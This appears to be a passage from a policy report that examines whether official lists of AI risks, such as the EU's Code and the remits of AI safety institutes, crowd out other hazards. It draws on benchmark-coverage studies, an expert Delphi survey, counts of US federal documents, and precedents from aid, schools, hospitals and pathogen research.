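Prandi and colleagues started from existing tests and asked whether the benchmarks that AI developers publicly report could show that a model complies with the EU's Code. They found 23 benchmarks in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out those that mainly test skills such as coding and mathematics, and kept five whose questions might reveal something about the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult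 expert-written questions, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the items on the Code's list that the question tested. It had first agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. (A question can have several labels, so the shares for all the categories add up to more than 100%.) Across all six benchmarks, only 31 questions concerned hacking and 17 concerned CBRN. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research, the capabilities most central to loss of control.

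These numbers reflect the choice of benchmarks as much as the state of testing. Nearly 60% of the questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects that nobody would expect to cover self-replication. A benchmark labelled SecureBio, presumably from the biosecurity group of that name, was among the 23 that developers used but not among the six. AISI's RepliBench isn't among the six either. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidential ones, but they were concerned with the evidence companies offer the public, and the zeros are informative about that.

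The labels also inflate some categories. Gemini counted 88,648 MMLU exam questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues then used their own judgement to group the labels under the Code's four compulsory risks, because the Code doesn't say which labels belong where. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, against 0.4% for loss of control, but nearly all of that 88.2% consists of questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

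Even with these corrections, the study is evidence against the idea that officials simply listed the risks that had tests. A list built from the public benchmarks of 2025 would have started with hallucination and bias. Secret tests for weapons risks might have added to that list, but they wouldn't explain why officials left bias out.

### Choosing the risk and choosing the test

A streetlight effect could distort the choice of risks or the choice of tests within a risk. The evidence that it distorts the choice of risks is mixed, because the EU's drafters considered measurability but still made discrimination optional.

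In almost every risk category, evaluators substitute easy tests for harder ones. They assess biological weapons risk with an exam, manipulation by a change on a 100-point scale, and loss of control by whether a model can copy files. Vaccaro and colleagues find the same habit in red-teaming, which usually stops as soon as the model produces something harmful, without testing whether a user could have acted on it. Readers can easily miss the substitution. A minister who hears that a model "exceeds experts in biosecurity" may picture a novice doing lab work with its help, when the evidence is the model's answers to a set of questions.

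The way evaluators count results has a similar effect. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on simple proportions, such as the share of answers that were harmful. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. One easy improvement, which Yu and colleagues suggest, is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. These rates look similar, but requests for hateful or toxic content were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, so by this measure people would get harmful answers to them about six times as often as to requests about self-harm.

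Better tests of the weapons risks take far more time. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours in all, and two new leading models came out before the trial ended. AISI published on Mythos in six days, which no laboratory trial could match. Using a question set may be a sensible way to save time, provided that someone occasionally checks what the scores mean.

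Vaccaro and colleagues propose running a number of full uplift trials, working out statistically how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and using the result to estimate the uplift from each new model. Researchers would save further trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift crossed a danger threshold. The method needs many comparable trials, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the existing ones had small samples, lacked proper control groups or used inconsistent methods. The largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, had only nine successes. Until there are more comparable trials, nobody can say how much extra danger a ten-point rise in a biology score represents.

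## Are other hazards crowded out?

Critics say governments neglect certain hazards. These build up over several years as people, companies and governments use AI, so pre-release tests of a model reveal little about them, and each also has its own difficulty.

Concentration of power means a few companies, or a government, using AI to gain wealth and control that nobody else can contest. Suppose a ministry replaces 5,000 clerks with one supplier's software and can no longer do the work without it. Auditors could find out what the contract cost, but the supplier's hold over the ministry would be much harder to measure and might not become visible until the two had a dispute.

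Statistics on unemployment and inequality don't show how much AI contributed to either. Cause and effect are hard to separate in emotional dependence, because lonely people may turn to chatbots and chatbots may also make people lonelier. Researchers could try to settle this by randomly assigning people to months of heavy use, but that would be hard to justify, especially for teenagers.

Some fear that shared knowledge will erode and people will stop agreeing on basic facts as AI produces more false or personally tailored content. This is hard to test by experiment because even people who never use AI read and hear what it produces, so a comparison group is hard to find. Interacting AI agents may collude or pass errors to one another even when each behaves well alone. Testing every combination is difficult because 20 agents can form more than a million different groups.

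The gradual loss of human influence differs from loss of control in the EU's Code because it can happen without any model acting against instructions. A bank might let software shortlist loan applications, then approve or reject them, then revise the lending rules. Each step could look sensible at the time, and there would be no incident to report.

### How serious do experts think these hazards are?

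If experts thought these hazards were minor, institutes would have a good reason to leave them alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which panellists can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts on the panel, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel rated 24 risks from a classification that researchers had built from 74 earlier frameworks.

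For each risk within their expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who put 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 2.55 and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The panellists did this twice, first assuming that nobody made new efforts against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

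The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by two others that stayed above 10% in the second scenario.

| Risk | Average severity without new efforts | Chance of catastrophe without new efforts | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
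| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Environmental harm | Not in the top five | Above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Not in the top five | Above 10% | 11% |

Of the five risks that stayed above 10%, two match risks that governments have named. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the model itself, so it covers most of the EU's compulsory list. The other three are environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of them is among the EU's four specified risks or named in CAISSI's remit.

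The panel rated power centralization about as severe as weapons, so severity alone can't explain why institutes have teams working on weapons but no known team working on concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that this risk might survive sensible precautions. Ordinary people have influence partly because companies and governments need their work, their thinking and their consent. If AI can replace these, strikes, boycotts and votes lose some of their force, which a safety team at an AI company can't fix.

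### How far can the survey be trusted?

The probabilities look too high. Even with pragmatic efforts, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than others. An estimate of 11% is less striking when even the lowest is above 5%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

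The wording could have raised the figures for some hazards more than others. If two million workers each lost $50,000 in pay, the total would be $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of a year's world output and very different from a million deaths. Panellists may have had the money in mind when they rated unemployment and the deaths when they rated weapons. Security disasters are also easier to picture than gradual social change, which biases the ratings the other way. Saeri and colleagues described the pragmatic efforts in a single sentence, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

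Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Thirty-four claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems, so the 12% for environmental harm comes from a small group who may be especially concerned about it. About 79% of the panellists whose region is known came from Europe or North America. The contributors include Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, so the two sets of priorities aren't fully independent. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to Saeri and colleagues it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

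One question avoids the problem of small groups, because all the panellists could choose the three risks that worried them most, whatever their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralization came second, with 23.5%. Environmental harm and unemployment were not in the top five. The evidence that experts take a risk as seriously as weapons is therefore better for concentrated power than for environmental harm or unemployment.

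Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked 8th in that question but 20th for severity. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, such as deaths, money and privacy, but not mental health. A hazard that mostly makes people lonely or anxious could hardly score high on it, which is an example of the streetlight effect in a survey about priorities.

The survey also isn't enough to decide where an institute should assign its next ten researchers, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which risks more research would reduce. Even if a hazard is grave, an institute may be able to learn very little about it.

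### What American federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 24 categories to 684 US federal documents about AI whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, it measures breadth (the share of documents that mention the risk) and depth (the share of those that also set out explicit measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more).

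| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with explicit measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Overreliance, including emotional dependence | 82 | 12% | 24 | 29% |
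| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9% | 16 | 25% |
| Loss of shared reality | 41 | 6% | 12 | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Interacting agents | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

Five times as many documents mention weapons and cyberattacks as mention power centralization, although the panel rated the two risks about equally severe. The ratio may be higher, because an appendix to the paper swaps the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories. If it also swaps their counts, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks. Only one of the 684 documents contains explicit measures against concentrated power.

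But weapons don't dominate the documents. They rank tenth of the 24 risks by breadth, or seventh if the higher count is right, and dangerous capabilities rank ninth. The most common subject is security flaws in AI systems, which concerns attacks on AI more than attacks that use it. Discrimination is close behind weapons in breadth and equal to them in depth, although neither the institute's remit nor the newest American statutes name it.

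California's law names a model that evades control as a hazard, yet the federal documents cover AI pursuing its own goals as rarely as environmental harm. Hung and colleagues suggest that documents tend to pass over risks that are technically difficult or that raise questions of fairness on which people struggle to agree. That would explain the gaps without any competition between hazards.

The counts are also a better measure of attention than of protection. They include bills that never passed, and a minor proposal counts as much as a major executive order. A language model classified the documents, after researchers compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The counts omit secret documents and any that followed the incidents of 2026.

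The most serious limitation is that the collection mostly leaves out general laws. Hung and colleagues mainly set out to compare coverage with the Delphi panel's ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. They convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on a given risk that also mention the sector. For fraud, the panel gave finance the highest rating, which converts to 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. Measured by breadth, finance has the widest gap of any sector. Yet American banks already work under detailed rules, most of which never mention AI. Antitrust law also applies to some concentrations of power, employment law to some job losses, and environmental law to some data centres. Nobody has yet measured how much of each hazard those laws cover.

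### Does worry about catastrophe distract people?

The complaint about distraction is older than most of the official lists. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls for a return to present concerns, including military misuse of AI and an economic system poorly suited to it. It also argues that work on these would help prevent the longer-term dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments. The 10,800 participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term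 risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, quotes the same findings.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. It is less conclusive for institutes, which have to pay for a second team to work on a second hazard, whereas a person can worry about both at once. Reading a few headlines is also weaker exposure than years of speeches and summits. Still, the experiments show that the total amount of concern about AI isn't fixed, and alarm about catastrophe may have drawn money from subjects unrelated to AI.

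### Did the named risks take anything from the others?

Whether an institute crowded out a hazard depends on what it would have done if weapons, hacking and loss of control had received less attention, which nobody can observe. Budgets, staff, other bodies and shared methods provide partial evidence.

Crowding out is most likely when the total budget is fixed. If the budget grows, a hazard's share can fall while its funding rises. For example, if AISI spent 20% of a £60m budget on studying AI's effects on society, and the budget then rose to £90m while the share fell to 15%, the funding would rise from £12m to £13.5m. AISI's planned funding was nearly flat until the government promised it more in October 2026, so any crowding out should appear in the 20 months before that.

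Counts of AISI's blog posts are weak evidence of crowding out. As posts on cyberattacks multiplied in 2026, posts on safeguards fell from six to none, while posts on effects on society fell much less. Safeguards exist largely to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing models, so if cyber work displaced anything, it seems to have displaced mostly other security work. The numbers are small, and some safeguards work may have appeared under other headings.

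Evidence about staff is scarcer, but the few known appointments at AISI don't suggest that people were moved away from work on society. Specialists can't easily switch subjects, since a virologist, for example, could contribute little to a study of loneliness. Teams working on different hazards are more likely to compete for what they all need, such as software engineers, managers and days of access before a model's release. Those days are enough to run a set of automated questions but too few for a month-long study of emotional dependence, however much money the institute has.

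Other bodies have worked on several of the hazards. Britain's AI Economics Institute covers jobs, an EU contract covers social risks such as discrimination, and Singapore has tested for stereotypes. It makes little difference to the public whether AISI or another competent body does the work, unless the work needs something only AISI has.

Methods developed for named risks have also helped with others. AISI's persuasion research gave it experience running large experiments on people, which it could also use in its studies of AI companionship. Timing human experts, as its cyber tests do, would suit research on which office jobs AI can do. No similar method is available for concentrated power or the loss of shared knowledge. Methods seem to spread to hazards that researchers can study by giving people tasks or asking them questions.

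Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with the favorable view taken here. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that the AI safety field, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks, has taken over terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" and stripped them of their engineering meaning. Older industries start from an agreed limit on danger. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Their criticism mainly concerns military AI, where the older standards do apply. There was no established test to displace for questions such as whether a chatbot helps a novice make a virus, though a limit on the acceptable danger would still be useful.

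### Bias and concentrated power

Bias looks like the clearest case of crowding out, because in February 2025 a minister, Peter Kyle, ruled out work on it by name while stressing security.

A shortage of money or staff doesn't explain the decision, though. Tests for bias already existed, and running one would have cost AISI very little compared with building a simulated company network. AISI also had no visible bias team to reassign. Work on weapons and hacking therefore probably didn't use up money or people that would otherwise have gone to bias.

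The focus on security may have crowded out bias in a weaker sense, because an institute more closely identified with security had less room for a subject that didn't fit. But Kyle could have stressed security and kept bias in the remit, as he did in practice with persuasion and emotional dependence. Excluding bias was a separate political choice, made alongside the focus on security.

Some of the work continues in the two programmes Kyle named and in universities, which still publish bias tests. British equality law also applies to employers whether or not they use software to choose candidates. Britain mainly lost the chance for government to test models for bias before release, rather than an existing programme. That loss matters because very few other bodies have the access to run such tests.

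There is a stronger case that concentrated power has been neglected, although nobody dropped any work on it. Experts rate it about as severe as weapons, but almost no federal document covers it in detail, and none of the published institute budgets, grants or contracts is mainly about it. Competition authorities can act against a dominant company, but they have no power over a government that uses AI to entrench itself. It is much less clear that the focus on weapons caused this neglect. Without the alarm about weapons, ministers would have had little reason to create an institute that studied concentrated power. AISI would also be badly placed to study it, because it can test new models only while the companies whose power it would be studying agree to give it access.

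## What happened in other fields when official lists named the targets?

There is little direct evidence of what official lists of AI risks cause, because no government has given one AI institute such a list and left a similar institute without one. In foreign aid, schools, hospitals and disease research, official priorities have existed long enough for researchers to compare what happened before and after they were set, and sometimes with and without them.

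### Aid: the Millennium Development Goals

World leaders adopted the UN Millennium Declaration in 2000. A year later, UN officials turned parts of it into the Millennium Development Goals, most of them due by 2015. The eight goals had 21 targets and 60 indicators, and covered subjects such as poverty, primary schooling, deaths in childbirth and HIV. The officials meant them for reporting progress, but by 2005 the UN was urging countries to build their national plans around them.

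*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) brings together 11 studies, each on one goal or target. The studies looked at the whole world, so they had no comparison group of donors without goals. The nearest thing to a measurement of the goals' effect is a comparison of the aid donor governments promised before and after 2001. The table gives yearly averages in billions of 2011 dollars, and the totals add up the four main categories of aid.

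| Aid for | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 | Share of total, first and last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.41 | 2.14 | 5.72 | 1%, 7% |
| Other health | 2.31 | 4.12 | 5.33 | 6%, 6% |
| Education | 3.65 | 7.38 | 9.62 | 10%, 12% |
| Water and sanitation | 3.56 | 3.80 | 5.88 | 10%, 7% |
| Agriculture | 2.76 | 2.83 | 4.58 | 7%, 5% |
| Food crops (part of agriculture) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Under 1% |
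| Economic infrastructure, such as roads and power | 11.84 | 11.52 | 18.19 | 32%, 22% |
| Total | 37.2 | 54.1 | 83.4 | |

Aid for HIV grew 14-fold while total aid slightly more than doubled. Water had a target too, but aid for it grew by only about two-thirds, the same as aid for agriculture, so both lost share. Having a target was clearly not enough to secure a larger share of aid. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call some targets "poor cousins", including those on hunger and employment, which the target on income poverty overshadowed.

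Absolute losses were rarer and didn't last. Aid for food crops fell by 37% in the first six years and aid for economic infrastructure fell by about 3%, but both later rose well above their starting levels. Hunger became a top political priority after the 2008 food crisis, and Fukuda-Parr and colleagues attribute this to the crisis rather than the goals.

Even the HIV money is doubtful evidence that the list steered funding. Nattrass, who wrote the HIV study, argues that the campaign for HIV money mostly shaped the list, rather than the reverse. Activists had already begun to raise money, and Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, made sure the disease got onto the list and then used the list to ask for more.

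The goals did more visible damage within the subjects they covered. At a 1995 conference in Beijing, governments had agreed a 13-point programme for women's equality, and Sen and Mukherjee found that the gender goal sidelined all but one of the points. The education goal covered primary schooling and pushed aside adult literacy and the quality of teaching. Total aid for education more than doubled, so adult literacy may have lost only attention. Whether it also lost money can't be determined from the totals.

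Ease of measurement explains some of these choices but not others. Measles vaccination was one of only three indicators for child deaths, though measles caused about 4% of deaths among under-fives. Diaz-Martinez and Gibbons suspect that officials chose it because the vaccine was easy to deliver. Deaths in childbirth got their own goal, although they were notoriously hard to count. School enrolment, child survival and access to water all improved, though the poorest people often gained least. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the goals.

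### Schools: what happened to untested subjects

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed by President Bush in January 2002, required American schools to test pupils every year, at first in reading and mathematics. Schools that didn't make enough progress faced sanctions. The law created, on a national scale, the situation that the teachers and parents in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper had argued about a decade earlier.

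The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a nationally representative survey of 349 school districts. In 44% of districts, officials said that elementary schools had added time for English or mathematics and cut time for something else. These cuts averaged 145 minutes a week, about a third of the affected subjects' previous time. Social studies fell from 239 to 164 minutes a week in the districts that cut it, and science from 226 to 152. If the other 56% of districts cut nothing, the average loss across the country was about 64 minutes a week.

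Those figures depend on officials' memories of the previous five years, and schools might have cut science anyway. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) addresses both problems. Some states had introduced similar testing and penalties before the federal law, so the law changed much less for them. Dee and colleagues compared how far these states and the others departed from their earlier trends after 2002. For classroom time, they used four rounds of a national survey between 1993 and 2008 that asked teachers about their current hours.

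The study found that the law moved time from untested subjects, science and social studies, to reading without changing the total time spent on core subjects. The untested subjects therefore lost hours, not just a share of the total. The law also raised spending by about $570 per pupil, or 7%, but this didn't prevent the loss, because schools can more easily use money to hire better-qualified teachers than to lengthen the week.

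Pupils improved in only some of the measured subjects. On a national test that carried no rewards or penalties, the law raised the mathematics scores of fourth-graders (nine- and ten-year-olds) by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 9% of the others. Dee and Jacob found no gain in reading, the subject that had received the extra time.

Science may not have suffered much either. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2011) compared schools under more and less pressure from the law and found that pressure had neutral or positive effects on low-stakes tests in reading, mathematics and science. Pupils who read better might learn more in a shorter science lesson. So the strongest evidence of crowding out in any of these fields concerns teaching hours, and the evidence on what children learned is much more reassuring. Like teaching hours, counts of an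 institute's staff or publications measure effort, not what the institute found out.

### Hospitals: waiting times in England

From 2001, the British government gave every health service organisation in England a yearly rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 measures. A few "key targets", mostly about waiting times, counted most. The government published the ratings, and managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings or such penalties, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

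*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared hospital waiting times in the four UK countries. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients in England who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. The journalist Nicholas Timmins later wrote that English waits fell "sharply and steadily", in a passage that the LSE uses to publicise Bevan's research.

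The ambulance figures separate the effect of naming a target from the effect of enforcing it. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some still managed only 40%. When the target began to count towards star ratings in 2002–03, performance jumped, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In 2004–05, official records showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said that they had. Across the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the extent of the gaming is unknown.

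Patients whom the targets didn't cover were also harmed. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, probably an underestimate. Ambulances queued outside emergency departments with patients on board because the four-hour clock started only when the patients went in. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care.

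Bevan and Hood accept that reported waits improved dramatically but say nobody knows how much of the gain was real or what was lost elsewhere. The comparison with Scotland and Wales makes it unlikely that the whole gain was false. Bevan and Hood don't recommend abolishing targets, because the alternatives also have well-known problems.

### Pathogens: the priority list and Disease X

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, no licensed vaccine against it existed. The World Health Organization responded with a list, first drawn up in December 2015, of the diseases that most urgently needed research. To qualify, a disease had to be able to cause an epidemic and had to lack adequate vaccines or treatments. The second condition works against a streetlight effect because it directs researchers to diseases for which they have few tools. The list sets no numerical targets, and nobody is punished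 for ignoring it.

CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, started in 2017 with about $460m and chose its first three targets from the WHO's list of priority diseases: Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. Because this was largely new money, other diseases are less likely to have lost funding in absolute terms, though there is no comparison group to confirm this. Outbreaks also influenced both research and the list. An Ebola vaccine was already on trial in Guinea before the WHO drew up its list, and Zika moved up from the second rank of priorities after it became an international emergency in 2016.

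At the end of 2025, none of CEPI's first three diseases had a licensed vaccine. Their outbreaks are small and irregular, so large trials are difficult whether or not the diseases are on a list.

In February 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people, to its list of priority diseases. Some AI texts include a similar placeholder for unknown risks. Nobody can develop a vaccine for an unidentified disease, so CEPI funded methods that could be adapted quickly to any new one. Between late 2018 and early 2019 it backed teams at Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the German company CureVac.

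Covid-19 tested the idea within two years, and these three projects did badly. Queensland abandoned its vaccine because it caused false positives in HIV tests, CureVac's first version was only about 48% effective, and Imperial's never reached a large trial. Work on MERS, a named disease, proved more useful. Oxford's researchers had already tried a MERS vaccine in people and adapted its design, while the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines stabilised the virus's spike protein with a method that scientists had worked out on MERS. But the new virus was a close relative of a listed one, so this was an easy test for the named part of the list. Vaccines against a virus from an unstudied family would have depended much more on general methods.

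The WHO moved further in that direction in 2024, when more than 200 scientists reviewed over 1,600 pathogens by family so that research on one member would help against its relatives.

### How much of this applies to AI institutes?

The four cases differ in what backed the list and in whether people could do more work without taking time or money from something else.

| Field | Numerical target? | Penalty? | Could the total grow? | Matters outside the list |
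|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Yes | No | Yes, it doubled | Lost share; some lost money for a few years |
| Schools | Yes | Yes | Money yes, hours no | Lost hours, with no clear loss of learning in science |
| English hospitals | Yes | Yes | Partly | Serious harm in some documented cases |
| Pathogens | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| AI institutes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Budgets yes, access to unreleased models much less | Disputed |

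The remits of most AI institutes resemble the WHO's list or the ambulance target before 2002. The American institute's remit names cybersecurity and biosecurity but sets no number of tests, and no published rule requires the dismissal of a director who neglects one of them. The ambulance figures suggest that such a list would have a weak effect by itself. That fits the British case, where AISI kept studying emotional dependence although the minister's letter didn't mention it.

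The EU is a partial exception, because companies that breach the AI Act can be fined. But the AI Office faces no such penalty, so the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe is more likely to appear in companies' risk assessments than in the Office's own research.

Because institutes' budgets are growing, aid is the better guide to how they spend money. But the days of access they get before a model's release are more like the school week, because extra money can't easily add more of them. Unlisted risks should therefore be crowded out first in pre-release testing, and last in work such as surveys, which needs no early access.

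Secrecy makes it hard to check whether official lists have had similar effects on AI institutes. Dee and colleagues could track changes in science lessons because thousands of teachers had reported their hours before and after the law. In England, the patient survey and the inspectors revealed much of the gaming. Outsiders have no comparable source of information about AI institutes. Existing institutes are also few, young and very different from one another, so Singapore can't serve as a comparison the way Scotland did for England.

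The hospital evidence would become much more relevant if ministers judged institutes by numbers. The American institute already publicises how many evaluations it has completed. If that number decided next year's budget, staff could double it by running short question sets on minor model updates, while an eight-week laboratory trial would still count as a single evaluation.

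## What is the case for concentrating on measurable catastrophic risks?

When AISI explained in May 2025 how it chose its subjects, it mentioned severe and widespread harm, threats to national security, dangers that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that a government body could best deliver. Measurability is a reason to respond to those dangers with testing, but the institutes don't claim that a risk deserves attention because it is easy to measure.

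Ministers, institutes and their supporters have each made parts of the case, but nobody has set out the whole of it in one place. Taken together, their argument is roughly that an institute should concentrate on a few grave dangers that it can test for. They argue that AI-enabled weapons, or AI systems that escape control, could do extreme, irreversible damage, and that only governments have the secret knowledge, secure sites and access to unreleased models that evaluators need. Evaluators can check the results of such tests, and companies and ministers can act on them. Supporters also argue that an institute with a narrow remit is more likely to survive a change of government, and that other regulators already deal with other harms.

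### Extreme and irreversible harm

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes the strongest claims about the severity of the risks. It proposes a much larger American institute, CAISI+, that would focus on large-scale risks such as loss of control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described its subjects as the "gravest of risks".

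Some harms are worth testing for before a model's release because they cannot be undone. If a bank's lending model unfairly refuses people, a court can order the bank to compensate them, so evidence that arrives after release is still useful. No government can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, so evidence of that risk may be nearly useless if it arrives after release.

The proposal's evidence is weaker than its language suggests. It notes that evaluators couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, could help novices make bioweapons. It also cites a 442% rise in AI-enhanced voice phishing in 2024, which is a serious problem for the victims but is little evidence of catastrophic risk. The Federation of American Scientists replies that even people who doubt particular disaster scenarios often support better evaluations.

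Khlaaf and Myers West ask who decided that catastrophes should count for most. They draw on Chauncey Starr, the pioneer of risk analysis, who distinguished societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many people) from individual risk (the yearly chance that one person dies). If society gives more weight to individual harm, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day, because each additional day harms that person more than the last. Starr thought that autocracies and armies gave too much weight to societal risk, while democracies used both scales. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a choice that belongs to elected bodies.

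That criticism fits the companies' own safety frameworks better than it fits AISI, whose remit comes from ministers who answer to Parliament. But Kyle's letter set no tolerable level of risk, and the point about individual harm still stands, because an institute looking for risks of mass casualties won't give much weight to a person who loses a career to a biased hiring model. The named risks aren't distinctly severe either. Experts in the Delphi survey rated concentrated power about as severe as weapons, and concentrated power might be just as hard to reverse.

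### What can only governments do?

In AISI's founding paper, the UK government wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because such evaluations require very sensitive knowledge. It added that most tests of leading models took place inside the companies, where outsiders couldn't verify the results. AISI has since made a similar claim about the expertise of state-backed evaluators.

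The argument from secret knowledge is most convincing for nuclear weapons, because a university can't hold the information needed to check a model's answers about warhead design. It is less convincing for other weapons. Scale AI, a private company, built the American institute's chemistry benchmark, and the EU has hired a nonprofit to lead its CBRN work. The American institute itself may not have the most sensitive knowledge, because the Commerce Department put it in charge of unclassified evaluations.

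Secure sites matter because some tests require a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The evaluator then has to host a copy, which a foreign intelligence service could steal. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by hostile states. It wouldn't need to be large. The proposal cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1, an older model. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the national laboratories.

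But the proposal also cites a warning from Gladstone AI, a consultancy, that existing data centres and AI companies aren't secure enough, and that reaching the necessary level will take new research. A government could thus build a secure site, but the American institute doesn't yet have one that meets this standard. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that without one, the institute couldn't safely host models and its evaluations would be severely limited.

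AISI advertises priority access to the leading models, but companies decide whether to grant it. In 2024 AISI hoped that a planned law would give it more power and independence, but two years later it still needed companies' consent. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government tests play if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. AI Now has called for evaluation that is "insulated from industry partnerships", because superficial tests might make unsafe systems appear safe.

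A law could fix this. The Federation of American Scientists wants the White House to study whether the government needs new powers to obtain models for safety tests, and to report any gaps to Congress. But early access would help an institute test for any hazard, including bias, so it supports government testing in general. Only the government's secret knowledge and secure sites are reasons to focus on weapons risks.

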